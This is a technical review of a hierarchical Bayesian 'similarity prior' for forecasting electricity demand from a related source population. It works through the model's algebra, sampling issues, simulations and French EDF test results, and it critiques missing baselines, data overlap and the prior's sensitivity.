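The target's data can still affect parameters that they do not measure, because all the coefficients share the same q and the same spread. Suppose a simpler model has one level for each month, and the target's record covers only July to December. Its six coefficients are 0.47, 0.48, 0.50, 0.50, 0.52 and 0.53. They move q from its prior mean of 1 to about 0.5, and the model treats January's coefficient as another draw from the same distribution. If the source's January level is 120, the target's January forecast is about 60. Under the vague priors, and ignoring error in the six coefficients and in the source's levels, the 95% range is roughly 52 to 68.

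The scatter of the observed coefficients determines how uncertain the forecast is. If the coefficients were 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the forecast would still be 60, but its range would widen to 13–107.

In the real model the seasonal pattern is a sum of waves, so a half-year record measures combinations of parameters rather than missing some parameters entirely. Suppose two waves, of sizes a and b, move together from July to December and in opposition from January to June. In the source, a = 20 and b = 10. The target's autumn data show that a + b = 15 but do not determine a − b, which matters in spring. A non-informative prior puts no useful limit on a − b either, which is why the fits to short records failed so badly.

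A prior with a spread of 0.1 gives the two waves standard deviations of 2 and 1. If q = 0.5, the prior centres are 10 and 5, which already add up to 15, so a − b = 5, half the source's value. If q stays at 1, 15 units must come off the source's total, mostly from the wave with the larger prior standard deviation. This gives a = 8 and b = 7, so a − b is only 1. Because a is then six prior standard deviations from its centre, the posterior would strongly favour a lower q or a larger spread. In Launay and colleagues' six-month test on real demand, the informative prior reduced the average forecast error from 224% to 3.6%.

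This use of q assumes that the similarity coefficients are exchangeable. They aren't for the previous section's half-size copy, where the true coefficients are 0.5 for the seasonal parameters and the heating slope and 1 for the other seven parameters. If the target's record determines the coefficients for only five of the seasonal parameters, the average of the 13 known coefficients is (6 × 0.5 + 7 × 1)/13 = 0.77. Using q alone, the model would set the remaining seasonal parameters at 77% of the source's values instead of the correct 50%. The estimated spread of the coefficients would be about 0.26, so the forecast would at least be suitably uncertain.

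As a remedy, Launay suggests in the closing chapter of his thesis that the coefficients be split into two blocks, one for parameters that grow with the population, such as the waves and the heating slope, and one for parameters that do not, such as the day-type factors and the threshold. The prior for the second block would stay centred on 1, while the prior for the first would be centred on ρ, the average ratio of the target's demand to the source's. In the example ρ is 0.5, which would give the missing coefficients the right values. The analyst would have to calculate ρ from matching calendar days, since comparing a target's autumn with a source's whole year would mix up the effects of size and season.

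### Reaching unseen parameters through the source's correlations

The correlations in Σ also let the target's record update parameters it doesn't cover. Suppose the record covers only the summer, so it determines the level but, with no cold days, carries no direct information about the heating slope. In the source, the estimates of the level and the slope have a correlation of −0.6, so if the level estimate is too low, the slope estimate is probably too high. If the target's level turns out to be 2 units above the centre of its prior, the model therefore lowers its estimate of the slope.

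The size of the adjustment depends on the spread. A larger spread increases the variance of the level but not its covariance with the slope, so the model attributes more of the gap to variation in the level that is unrelated to the slope. The table uses the same numbers as before, with l = 1.

| Spread, 1/√r | Prior correlation of level and slope | Change in slope when the level is 2 units higher |
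| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.60 | −0.24 |
| 0.02 | −0.26 | −0.05 |
| 0.1 | −0.03 | −0.002 |

At a spread of 0.1, almost none of the source's correlation carries over. A small l restores it by enlarging Σ/l relative to the tolerance, and at l = 0.01 the correlation is back to −0.42. Gaps between the two datasets therefore favour a small l if they follow the source's pattern of correlations, and a large spread if they look independent.

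The source's correlations may also be the wrong ones to borrow. Σ describes the errors in the source's estimates, so its correlations reflect which parameters are hard to tell apart in the source's data, not which parameters tend to differ together between populations. A group of customers with unusually high base demand might well have unusually high heating demand too, whatever the sign of the correlation in Σ. The distinction hardly matters when the two populations are nearly identical, because the gaps are then mostly estimation error.

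### Where the gain comes from

Launay suspects that the correlations matter more than this arithmetic implies. In his closing chapter, he conjectures that much of the benefit of the informative prior comes from the form of the covariance matrix Σ/l, which gives the target the source's pattern of correlations in advance. If so, rescaling the mean contributes less than the correlations do.

To check the conjecture, he proposes splitting the covariance matrix into three components:

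Σ = v · D S Dᵀ

The names of the components come from the ellipsoid that a normal distribution forms around its centre. The volume v is the determinant of Σ to the power 1/d. The shape S is a diagonal matrix whose entries multiply to 1 and determine the relative lengths of the ellipsoid's axes. The direction D is a rotation that sets which combinations of parameters the axes represent. With 18 parameters, the 171 numbers in Σ divide into 1 for volume, 17 for shape and 153 for direction.

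For the level and slope, with variances of 1 and 0.04 and a correlation of −0.6, the volume is 0.16. The ellipse is 6.3 times as long as it is wide, and its long axis tilts about 7 degrees from the level axis. Changing l from 1 to 4 reduces the volume to 0.04 but does not change the ellipse's proportions or tilt. The existing method therefore lets the target change only the volume and keeps the other 170 numbers at the source's values. Launay would also let the shape and direction vary, for instance by applying a small unknown rotation to D, and see which of the three the forecasts depend on.

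Launay and colleagues' later article does not include this experiment. The algebra gives some reason to doubt the conjecture, because the tolerance outweighs the source's correlations unless the spread is very small. The conjecture is most plausible where the target and source cover almost the same customers. Setting the off-diagonal entries of Σ to zero and refitting would be an easier test than estimating rotations. If the forecasts for an unseen season were just as good, the correlations could not be the main reason for the gain.

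### Fitting the model with current software

An analyst today would probably use Stan or PyMC instead of writing a Gibbs sampler. These general-purpose programs need only the forecasting equation, the layers of the prior and the data. By default, both run a form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses the slope of the log posterior density to update all the continuous unknowns at once. This method does not need conditional distributions in standard forms, so the analyst can replace the gamma priors with a prior directly on the spread, such as a half-normal distribution with a scale of 0.5.

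These programs also report two measures of whether the sampling has worked. R-hat compares the variation between several independent runs with the variation within each, and should be below 1.01. The effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would give as much information as the correlated ones. *Bayesian Workflow*, a tutorial for vangja, a Python forecasting package built on PyMC, reports both measures for a problem much like the electricity one. The target is 106 days of New York bicycle-share rides, and the source is 822 days of the city's maximum temperatures. With uninformative priors the fit fails both checks, and one coefficient has an effective sample size of only 227 from 4,000 draws. With the temperature series' yearly waves as the prior, R-hat is satisfactory for every parameter and the effective sample size is always above 2,300.

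A good result on these checks means that the sampler has explored the posterior thoroughly, but it isn't evidence that the source suits the target. The vangja example uses the source's posterior without similarity coefficients, which is the shortcut that Launay and colleagues reject. The two largest yearly coefficients went from −0.280 and −0.122 in the temperature fit to −0.279 and −0.123 after 106 days of bicycle rides, so the target had almost no influence on them.

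The similarity model would be harder to sample, particularly when the spread 1/√r is near zero. With a spread of 0.5 the coefficients can vary widely, but with a spread of 0.001 all 18 must lie within a few thousandths of q. Statisticians call this shape a funnel, with a narrow neck where the spread is small. Steps suited to the wide part are far too long for the neck, while steps short enough for the neck cross the wide part very slowly. Hamiltonian samplers often issue warnings about "divergences" and fail to enter the neck, so the sample contains too few small spreads and the datasets appear less alike than they are. Launay's vague prior for r worsens the problem because it gives small spreads substantial probability.

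The usual remedy is to rewrite the coefficients as k_j = q + z_j/√r, where each z_j has a standard normal prior. The sampler then draws the z_j, whose prior range does not depend on the spread. This form works best when the data are weak. The original form often works better for coefficients that the data determine precisely. A target with a half-year record is likely to have some coefficients of each kind. The link between θ and Kμ can be rewritten in the same way.

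The analyst can also leave k out of the sampling by using the averaged form of the prior from the previous section. This reduces the unknowns from 40 to 22 and stops the sampler from moving slowly through k and θ together. The neck of the funnel also gets wider, because the prior for θ cannot become narrower than Σ/l, however small the spread is. The analyst can recover the coefficients afterwards by drawing k once for each posterior draw, from the same normal distribution that the Gibbs sampler uses.

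The heating threshold remains difficult to sample. Hamiltonian samplers rely on the slope of the posterior density changing smoothly, but it jumps whenever the threshold passes the temperature of a day in the record. With many days at different temperatures, each jump is small and the sampler usually works. A target with only a few cold days may need shorter steps or a smooth curve in place of the kink at the threshold.

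## Tests on simulated data and French electricity demand

Launay, Philippe and Lamarche tested the prior with similarity coefficients on simulated data and on French electricity demand in *Hierarchical Bayesian modelling of the electricity load* (2011) and later revisions of that preprint. In a simulation the analyst chooses the true parameters, so it is easy to measure how close each method's estimates are to them. The French data provide a more realistic test, but none of the competing methods in that test had access to the source dataset.

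### Polynomials and autoregressions

The simplest simulation fits a polynomial curve to 200 source points and 10 target points. Launay and colleagues obtained the target's true coefficients by multiplying the source's by a factor between 0.5 and 1. In one version they multiplied every coefficient, so the target was a scaled copy of the source. In the other they multiplied only the first two.

In both versions of the simulation, the similarity prior gave better estimates of all the coefficients than maximum likelihood or a non-informative prior. The version with two altered coefficients is harder because no single multiplier fits. When the factor is 0.5, the true similarity coefficients are a mixture of 0.5s and 1s with a spread of about 0.25. A prior that matched them would be quite loose, but it would still help when there are only ten noisy data points.

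In the next simulation, each value in a series depends on the four before it:

yₙ = 1.7yₙ₋₁ − 0.23yₙ₋₂ − 0.833yₙ₋₃ + 0.3528yₙ₋₄ + noise

Launay and colleagues simulated 400 source observations and a target series of 100, 30 or 10 observations, repeating each case 100 times. Maximum likelihood and the non-informative prior did worse as the target got shorter, while the similarity prior still estimated the coefficients well. The shortest target is a severe test because only six of its ten values have four predecessors, and those six have to determine four coefficients and the noise variance. Shocks to the series also fade slowly, with the slowest part of the response shrinking by only 10% per step.

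The target's coefficients in this simulation were identical to the source's, so simply pooling the two series would have done no harm, and there was no difference for the similarity coefficients to capture. The results therefore show, as expected, that 400 extra observations from the same process are useful. Launay and colleagues mention trying many other autoregressive models but present only this one.

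### Counts, and the cost of trusting the source completely

The third simulation is more revealing, because one of the competing methods also uses the source. Each observation is a count, such as a year's accidents at one of many road junctions. Each count follows a Poisson distribution with its own rate, and the rates follow a gamma distribution with parameters a and b. Launay and colleagues simulated 5,000 source counts with a = b = 1, and between 25 and 500 target counts from one of three populations. The rates in these populations all have a variance of 1, with a mean of 1 (the same as the source), 1.5 or 2.

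They measured the mean squared error of the estimated rates under three priors for a and b: the similarity prior, a non-informative prior, and a prior that fixes a and b at the source's estimates. Fixing a and b worked best when the two populations were identical, but when they differed it did worse than the non-informative prior, which ignores the source. The similarity prior did well in both cases.

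Some algebra shows how large the penalty for fixing the values is. If a and b are known, the best estimate of the rate behind a count y is (a + y)/(b + 1), which pulls the count towards the group's average, a/b. With the source's values the estimate becomes (1 + y)/2. If the target's rates have mean m and variance 1, its expected squared error is

[m + 1 + (m − 1)²] / 4

The lowest error that any method could achieve is m/(b + 1), using the target's own b.

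| Average target rate | Lowest possible error | Error with a and b fixed at the source's values | Error from using each count as its own estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (same as source) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

Fixing the values of a and b does not increase the error when the populations match, but raises it by half when the target's average rate is twice the source's. Collecting more target counts does not reduce this increase, because the fixed prior does not change with the data. With the non-informative prior, a and b are estimated from the target alone, so the error falls towards the values in the second column as the counts accumulate, but with 25 counts the estimates are poor. Even the badly chosen fixed prior has half the error of the raw counts, in line with Morris's view that most of the benefit comes from having a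 second level at all.

The simulation has only two parameters, leaving only two similarity coefficients from which to estimate the overall similarity and the spread. For the most distant target, the true coefficients are 4 and 2. The prior presumably still worked because its top layer is so vague that a large mismatch loosens it until the target's own data dominate.

### A simulated year of electricity demand

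For his thesis, Launay simulated data from the electricity model, with parameters that mimic French demand at 10 a.m. up to a scaling factor. An ordinary weekday uses about 78 units before heating, each degree below 14°C adds 3 units, and the daily noise has a standard deviation of 2. The source dataset covers four years and the target dataset covers the next year, using real temperatures from September 1996 to August 2001. Launay then forecast a further year, using the average past temperature for each calendar day so that one harsh winter or hot summer would not determine the result.

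He varied the similarity by multiplying the seasonal coefficients and the heating slope by 1, 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 or 0.5, and he repeated each setting 300 times. Because the true parameters are known, he could leave the noise out of the comparison and measure only the distance between the forecast curve and the true one:

error = √[ (1/365) · sum over the year of (true demand without noise − forecast)² ]

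The advantage over the non-informative prior was largest when the populations were identical. It shrank as they diverged, but the similarity prior's error was still 15% lower on average. Launay found much the same when he changed only the heating threshold or one day-type factor. With identical populations, the similarity prior improved the estimates of every parameter. When he halved the seasonal coefficients and the heating slope, it improved the estimates of the seasonal coefficients and the heating threshold, but not those of the slope or the day-type factors.

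A 15% gain on this measure would barely improve a real forecast, whose error also includes the noise. In an ordinary regression with 18 coefficients and 365 days, the estimation error is about 2 × √(18/365) = 0.44 units when the noise is 2 units, so the total error is √(2² + 0.44²) = 2.05. Cutting the 0.44 by 15% lowers the total by less than 1%. When the simulated demand follows the model's equations exactly, a full year of target data is enough to estimate the model fairly well, so there is little to gain by borrowing. The simulation shows that the method does no harm on average when the populations are moderately different, but it does not test the case the method was designed for, in which the target lacks a whole season.

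### The French data

For the real data, Launay and colleagues use the same kind of equation for each half-hour of the day and add a small cooling effect, with an estimated slope above 16°C. They fix this threshold because air conditioning matters much less than electric heating in France and estimates of the threshold are unstable.

EDF used to supply all of France, but once the electricity market opened and customers could choose their supplier, the population it had to forecast began to change. The source population consists of "non-metered" customers, whose demand EDF calculates by subtracting the demand of metered customers from the total. The main target is the non-metered population of ERDF, the EDF subsidiary that manages the public network in 95% of continental France. This population includes roughly the same people as the source. A second target is a subset of the source with about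 half its demand.

The source record runs from July 2004 to July 2010. For the first set of tests, Launay and colleagues removed bank holidays and the days on either side of them, days with special peak tariffs, all of August and the end of December. They did this because the competing methods could not be expected to handle such interruptions. The errors below therefore apply to the easier days of the year.

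### Forecasting one month

The first comparison has a summer test and a winter test. For the summer test, Launay and colleagues fitted the model to 125 target days from December 2009 to June 2010 and forecast the 28 usable days of the following month. The target data covered only one winter, so for the winter test they fitted the model to 144 days from January to July 2010 and forecast backwards in time, over 38 days before January. They describe this window as the previous 30 days, but it must start earlier, probably in November, because 38 usable days cannot fit into 30 calendar days.

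Besides the non-informative prior, they tried three standard methods. Kernel estimation averages nearby observations instead of assuming an equation. Double exponential smoothing keeps running averages of the level and the seasonal cycles, giving the most weight to recent data. An ARIMA model predicts each value from recent values and recent prediction errors, and they used software to choose its exact form. For the winter test, they ran these three methods on the data in reverse order.

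| Method | Summer MAPE | Summer RMSE (MW) | Winter MAPE | Winter RMSE (MW) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity prior | 3.08% | 771 | 5.71% | 2,042 |
| Non-informative prior | 100.26% | 24,441 | 22.03% | 7,318 |
| Kernel estimation | 5.82% | 1,462 | 77.41% | 25,092 |
| Double exponential smoothing | 7.41% | 1,800 | 71.36% | 22,573 |
| ARIMA | 6.89% | 1,702 | 43.73% | 13,840 |

The similarity prior has about half the error of the best alternative in summer and about a quarter of it in winter. It is more accurate at every half-hour except on summer nights, when kernel estimation and ARIMA do about as well. Launay attributes this to how smooth demand is on July nights.

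Launay and colleagues expected forecasts to be more accurate in summer, when demand is smoother. This held for every method except the non-informative prior, whose error was more than four times larger in summer than in winter. The smoother demand didn't help that model because it had no summer data and its prior didn't limit the size of its seasonal waves.

For the second target, the half-sized subset, Launay and colleagues ran only the summer test, and only with the similarity prior. The errors were larger than for the main target, and the estimated similarity coefficients were further from 1.

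### The missing competitors

These results show convincingly that the electricity model needs outside information when it has seven months of data, but they are weaker evidence for the similarity prior specifically. The three standard methods used only 125 or 144 days of target data, while the similarity prior also used 1,099 days from almost the same customers. Some of the alternatives were also badly suited to the task. Double exponential smoothing comes from a paper on short-term forecasting, and here it had to forecast a month ahead. In the reversed winter data, demand climbs from July back to January, and a method that extrapolates from recent values could easily continue the climb through the milder days of autumn. That would explain errors of 40% to 80%, which are too large to be ordinary forecasting errors.

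The tests omit an obvious competitor, the source's forecast rescaled to the target. An analyst could fit the model to the source, divide the target's total demand by the model's predicted total over the days when both are known, and multiply the source's forecast by that ratio. If the target's total demand from December to June were 97% of the source model's prediction, the July forecast would be 0.97 times the source's. This requires estimating one number from the target's data instead of the full model's 40 unknowns.

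For the main target, such a forecast would probably be very good, because the two populations are nearly the same. The similarity prior has a real advantage only if the target differs from the source in more than size, for instance if its heating slope is steeper relative to its base demand. The second target might well differ in that way, since it is a particular part of the source population, but Launay and colleagues did not compare the methods on it.

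The French tests leave out two other simple ways of borrowing, which are pooling the records and using the source posterior unchanged as the target's prior. The Poisson simulation is evidence against the second when the populations differ, but it may not have hurt with two such similar groups of customers. Without these comparisons, we cannot tell how much of the improvement from 100% to 3% comes from the similarity coefficients and how much from having any sensible prior.

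### Did the source include the days to be forecast?

The one-month tests have a second problem. The source record runs to 31 July 2010, so it covers both forecast windows. If Launay and colleagues left those days in, the prior already contained information about the demand it was supposed to predict. They do not mention removing those days, and neither does Launay in his thesis.

The number of days does not show whether the source includes the forecast windows. The source has 1,099 usable days in both tests, although the forecast windows differ, so they evidently did not remove a separate window for each test. But they may have removed a longer period for both. In the target, their rules kept 59% of the days from December to June and 68% from January to July. At those rates, the 2,222 calendar days from 1 July 2004 to 31 July 2010 would give the source about 1,300 to 1,500 usable days. The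 actual total is at least 200 lower, for reasons they do not explain, and the forecast windows could be among the missing days.

Even if the overlap is there, it probably did not make the results look much better than they should. The 28 summer days would make up only 2.5% of the source, and they would affect the results only through a curve fitted to all years at once. If the model had a separate level for July, only about a seventh of whatever was unusual about July 2010 would enter that level, because the source covers seven Julys. The real model uses smooth waves instead of monthly levels and would probably absorb even less.

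The overlap between the source and target records on the days used for fitting may matter more. Bayes' rule combines a prior and a likelihood correctly only if they represent separate evidence. If the source and target cover almost the same customers on the same days, an unexpectedly high demand on a Tuesday in March appears in both, and the model counts it twice. In the summer test, all 125 target days fall within the source's dates. Counting these days twice would have little effect on the average forecast, since both records give similar values, but it would make the range around that forecast too narrow. Launay and colleagues report only point forecast errors and do not check whether actual demand falls within the predicted ranges as often as it should.

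Whether the overlap is a problem in the winter test depends on the test's purpose. Launay and colleagues present the test as a hard forecasting case, and a forecaster would not have next winter's data for any population. The overlap would be acceptable if a company wanted to reconstruct a customer group's demand from before it recorded that group separately, because it could then use all the source data from the missing period.

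### Forecasting six months from a shrinking record

In the second experiment, the non-informative prior failed as the target record shrank from 12 months to 6. Launay and colleagues forecast January to June 2011, well after the source record ends, so the two periods do not overlap. They smoothed the temperatures because demand responds to recent temperatures as well as the current one. They also raised the cooling threshold to 18°C and kept August in the target data.

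| Months of target data | Forecast months with no target data from the same season | Forecast MAPE, non-informative prior | Forecast MAPE, similarity prior | Forecast RMSE, similarity prior (MW) | Increase in RMSE on the fitted months from using the similarity prior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 0 | 2.01% | 1.94% | 738 | 1.3% |
| 10 | 2 | 3.18% | 2.21% | 883 | 2.8% |
| 8 | 4 | 16.72% | 3.26% | 1,318 | 4.3% |
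| 6 | 6 | 224.40% | 3.62% | 1,305 | 8.4% |

With a full year of data, the similarity prior makes little difference, as in Launay's simulation. It lowers the RMSE by 3%, from 763 to 738 MW. With ten months of data it lowers the RMSE by 41%, and with six months by almost 99%.

The last column shows that the similarity prior always does slightly worse than the non-informative prior on the months used for fitting, and the gap grows as the record gets shorter. An analyst who chose between the two by their fit to the available data would choose the wrong one every time. Holding back part of the target record would give a better comparison only if that part covered a whole season, because the non-informative prior fails at times of year that the fitted data do not cover.

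When a forecast month has no counterpart in the target data, the similarity prior seems to help by relying mostly on the source, rescaled to the target's size. Each shortening of the record leaves two more forecast months without a counterpart, yet the prior's RMSE rises only until four are missing. The target's autumn data are enough to set the scale, and losing May and June as well adds little error. Six months of data with borrowing give about the same error as ten months without it, 3.6% against 3.2%.

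The six-month row is also the least affected by double counting, because its target record starts in July 2010, the month the source ends. Longer records overlap the source more, by up to seven months for the full year.

The errors of a real six-month forecast would be larger than those in the table. The forecasts require a temperature for each day, and Launay and colleagues evidently used the temperatures that occurred, which a company forecasting the following spring in December would not know. In the simulation that mimics French demand, one degree changes demand on a 4°C weekday by nearly 3%, which is close to the error in the last row. The table is still a fair comparison of the priors, since the forecasts under both used the same temperatures.

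The experiment also covers only one winter and spring. Launay and colleagues average the errors over all 48 half-hours, but the half-hours share the same weather, customers and calendar, so they are far from 48 independent tests. For the shortest records, the priors' errors differ so much that this hardly matters, but the 3% gain with a full year of data could easily be due to chance.

The rescaled source forecast is missing here too, although it would have been easy to include. It requires dividing the target's demand from July to December 2010 by the source model's predictions for the same days, then multiplying the source model's spring forecast by that ratio. If this forecast matched the 3.6% error, the target would need little more than the right scale, and the individual similarity coefficients would add nothing to the forecast. A noticeably larger error would mean that the coefficients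 capture real differences in how the two populations use electricity.

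## What the coefficients say about whether two datasets cover the same population

Launay and colleagues argue that the estimated similarity coefficients, besides improving the forecast, measure how similar the two datasets are. This would help a company that holds two demand records and is unsure how much their customers overlap. Their French results partly support the idea. But the coefficients can all be near 1 for two populations with no customers in common, and many of them can be far from 1 for a target that lies wholly inside the source.

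### The two French populations

Launay and colleagues made this comparison using the summer test, in which they had fitted the model to the main target, which had nearly the same customers as the source, and to the half-sized subset. They plotted the posterior of every similarity coefficient at midday and found that the posteriors for the other 47 half-hours looked almost the same.

The coefficients' posteriors were narrow and close to 1 for the main target, but wider and further from 1 for the subset, where two were centred near 0.5. Those two belong to the offsets, which set the average level of demand over fixed parts of the year, so 0.5 is the natural value for a group with half the load. Across the 48 half-hours, the overall similarity q was also closer to 1 and less uncertain for the main target, and the spread 1/√r was smaller. The forecasts were better for the main target too.

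These signs are less independent than they look. Given r, the standard deviation of q is the spread divided by √18 in a model with 18 coefficients, and each coefficient has the spread as its prior standard deviation. A small spread therefore makes both q and the coefficients narrow. The forecast errors are also weak evidence, because small groups have more noise relative to their size. If customers vary independently, a random half of them has about 1.4 times the relative noise of the whole, so its forecasts would be worse even if its habits were identical.

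Launay's simulations give a broader test, because he set the true coefficients. As the target moved away from the source, q moved away from 1 and r fell clearly. The covariance scale l did not indicate similarity, because it varied a lot between simulated targets, around the same value at every degree of similarity. Launay advises reading q and r together, since q could be close to 1 while the individual coefficients differ widely.

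He also found that the model estimated the coefficients correctly when the two populations were identical, but that most of the seasonal coefficients were biased when he halved the seasonal parameters and the heating slope. He doesn't explain the bias, which follows from the way the model estimates k_j.

### Coefficients that the data cannot determine

A similarity coefficient k_j enters the model only through the product k_j·μ_j. If the source's estimate μ_j is zero, the product is zero for every value of k_j, so no amount of target data can distinguish between those values. The posterior of k_j is then its prior, a normal distribution with mean q and standard deviation 1/√r, where the other coefficients determine q and r.

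Parameters near zero have the same problem in a milder form. Write v_j for the variance of the target's own estimate of parameter j, and ignore correlations between parameters. Given q, r and l, the posterior mean of k_j is a weighted average of q and the ratio of the target's estimate to the source's. The weight on the ratio is

w_j = m_j / (m_j + r), with m_j = μ_j² / (Σ_jj/l + v_j)

Launay's simulation has eight wave coefficients, ranging in size from 0.5 to 27. With daily noise of 2 units, each has a standard error of about 0.51 in the source's four years of data and 1.03 in the target's single year. The simulation multiplies the waves by a day-type factor of about 0.14, which makes their coefficients harder to estimate. The smallest coefficient is about as large as its standard error in the source.

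The true coefficients of the half-size copy from earlier average 0.69. With l = 1, the model would estimate q at about 0.77 and the spread at about 0.25. The estimate of q would be above the true average because most of the weakly determined coefficients are 0.5s, and these hardly contribute to it.

| Size of the wave coefficient in the source | Weight on the data | Typical posterior mean of k_j (true value 0.5) |
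| --- | --- | --- |
| 27 | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| 7 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.77 |

This matches Launay's result. The undetermined coefficients default to q, which is close to 1, so they are correct when the populations are identical and wrong when they differ.

A plot of 18 narrow curves near 1 contains far fewer than 18 pieces of evidence, because with a spread of 0.02, even the coefficient for the largest wave in the simulation gets only 18% of its estimate from its own data and the other 82% from q. An analyst can detect this by comparing each coefficient's posterior standard deviation with the spread. In the example above, the coefficient for the wave of size 27 has a posterior standard deviation of 0.04 against a spread of 0.25, so the data have clearly determined it. For the wave of size 0.5, both are 0.25, so its curve shouldn't count as evidence.

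### Units and the choice of zero

A similarity coefficient is a ratio, so it makes sense only for quantities with a natural zero. Converting demand from megawatts to gigawatts divides the source's and the target's parameters by the same number, so k_j does not change. Moving the zero point changes k_j even though the data stay the same.

The heating threshold shows how large the effect can be. Say that it is 14°C in the source and 15°C in the target.

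| Temperature scale | Source | Target | Similarity coefficient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kelvin | 287.15 | 288.15 | 1.003 |
| Fahrenheit | 57.2 | 59.0 | 1.03 |
| Celsius | 14 | 15 | 1.07 |
| Degrees above 10°C | 4 | 5 | 1.25 |
| Degrees above 14.5°C | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

All five rows describe the same one-degree difference. An analyst working in kelvin would call the two thresholds practically equal, while one measuring from 14.5°C would get a coefficient of −1.

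The level in an ordinary regression behaves the same way, and analysts routinely move the zero because centring a variable on its average makes a regression easier to fit. If demand is 100 − 3T in the source and 94 − 2.4T in the target, where T is the temperature in °C, the coefficient for the slope is 0.8 wherever the zero is. The coefficient for the level is 0.94 if T is measured from 0°C, 1 from 10°C and 1.15 from 20°C.

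The wave coefficients, like their priors, depend on which day the analyst chooses as the start of the year. If the source's yearly wave peaks on day zero and the target's has the same height but peaks ten days later, the coefficient for the cosine part is 0.985 and no coefficient can represent the shift. If the analyst instead starts the year an eighth of a year away from the source's peak, the same ten-day shift gives coefficients of 1.16 and 0.81.

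Most of the parameters in the French model have a natural zero. A group with no customers has no demand, so ratios of offsets and heating slopes can be interpreted directly. For the threshold, the difference in degrees would be a better measure than the ratio. For each wave, it would be better to use the ratio of heights together with the shift in days.

### Size and behaviour

The half-size copy is the clearest case in which the coefficients mislead about whether two datasets share customers. If a company picks half of its customers at random as the target, they are all in the source and behave just like the others. The coefficients are still a mixture of 0.5s and 1s, which Launay describes as a very weak similarity. That description fits the lists of parameters, even though the populations could hardly be more similar.

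Launay's proposal to split the coefficients into two blocks removes this confusion. The spread of the size block around ρ, the ratio of the two groups' demand, shows whether the target is more than a scaled copy of the source. If the target's offsets are half the source's but its heating slope is 0.65 times the source's, it responds 30% more strongly to cold relative to its size, so it probably has a larger share of homes with electric heating. A single mean and spread for all the coefficients would hide this difference.

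Launay assigns the parameters to the two blocks by what they represent, but he also suggests estimating the grouping from the data. The prior for the coefficients could be a mixture of several normal distributions, and the model would estimate which component each coefficient came from. That might reveal unexpected groupings. With 18 coefficients, several of them poorly determined, the model would more likely recover the obvious division or find no stable grouping. The later article by Launay and colleagues keeps a single group.

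The day-type factors need separate care because the model forces them to sum to one in both datasets. The ratios of the target's seven factors to the source's, weighted by the source's factors, must therefore average exactly 1, even if one dataset covers a factory district and the other a holiday resort. Individual ratios can still reveal a difference, for example if one group uses much less on Sundays, but an average near 1 is not evidence that the populations are similar. The ratios also draw q towards 1 for every target.

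If the French subset were a random half of the population, the similarity coefficients for the heating slope and all the waves should be near 0.5, along with those for the offsets. Launay and colleagues mention only two curves near 0.5, both for offsets. Other coefficients may have been pulled towards q, as described above, because seven months of data determine many of the wave coefficients poorly. Or the subset may use electricity differently, for instance because it has a different mix of homes and small businesses. The published summaries are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Refitting the model after dividing both records by their average demand would help.

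### Similar behaviour without shared customers

If two regions have separate customers but the same number of homes, climate and mix of heating, every true coefficient is 1 and the spread is zero. By the French criteria, these regions are more similar than a source and a target made up of a random half of the source's customers, even though the regions have no customers in common.

A forecaster only needs to know whether the source's parameters suit the target, so it doesn't matter whether the two datasets cover the same customers. But it is a mistake to read the coefficients as a sign that they do. Launay and colleagues come close to this when they say that the estimates confirm their prior knowledge of which populations overlap.

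Other ways of measuring similarity through a model have the same limit. *On the two-dataset problem* (2019) considers data from two populations that may differ but have some aspects in common, such as medical records from several hospitals. Analysing all the records together may be invalid because hospitals differ in their patients and treatments. The paper measures the populations' similarity by prediction errors, which depend on how the data behave and how the researchers collected them.

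Sun and Zhang (2025), in *Quantifying Dataset Similarity to Guide Transfer Learning*, train one model on each dataset, test each model on the other dataset and average the two errors to get the Cross-Learning Score. A lower score means greater similarity. In one of the classification problems they analyse, when there is little noise, the score is approximately the angle between the two models' coefficient vectors divided by 180°, so an angle of 18° gives a score of about 0.1. Doubling all of one model's coefficients does not change the angle, so the kind of size difference that disturbs q does not affect the score. Size would matter with demand data and squared errors. A practical drawback for the French problem is that the analyst must first fit a usable model to the target alone, which a six-month record does not allow.

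A coefficient can also differ from 1 when both datasets cover the same customers, if their energy use changed over time. The French source covers six years, and the target covers only the last few months of them. If customers added heat pumps or insulation during those years, the target's heating slope would differ from the source's average slope, and its coefficient would move away from 1.

### How the prior on the spread affects the answer

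Most of the information about similarity is in the spread 1/√r, which the model has to estimate from at most 18 coefficients. Launay and colleagues give r a gamma prior with both parameters set to one millionth. This is equivalent to an inverse-gamma prior on the variance of the coefficients, a choice that has long been used but has a poor reputation.

*Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021) explains that the inverse gamma prior is popular because it yields a standard conditional distribution for the Gibbs sampler, but warns that the posterior can be sensitive to the very small values chosen for the prior's parameters. In *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, Gelman (2006) uses an example to show that these supposedly non-informative priors can cause serious problems. He recommends a flat prior on the standard deviation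 itself, or a half-t distribution (the positive half of a bell curve with heavy tails) when there are few groups. In a 2018 blog post, *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation*, he instead favours a half-normal distribution with a scale of 1.

An analyst might have estimates of 18 similarity coefficients, each with a standard error of 0.05, that scatter around their mean by exactly as much as those errors alone would produce. The data would then be compatible with a true spread of zero, but also with one of 0.03.

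| Prior | Median of the posterior for the spread |
| --- | --- |
| Gamma on r, both settings 0.001 | 0.034 |
| Gamma on r, both settings 10⁻⁶ | 0.007 |
| Gamma on r, both settings 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0007 |
| Flat on the spread | 0.019 |

The first three priors all look vague, but their answers differ by a factor of about 50. Each is nearly flat on a logarithmic scale down to a cut-off near the square root of the tiny setting. The data cannot rule out small values, so the posterior extends down to the cut-off, which therefore determines the answer.

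If the estimates scatter by 0.25 instead, all four priors give a spread between 0.25 and 0.26. The ranking of the two French populations is therefore probably reliable, since the subset has clearly different coefficients. But the estimated spread for the main target is unreliable, and this is where an analyst would be tempted to conclude that two datasets cover the same population.

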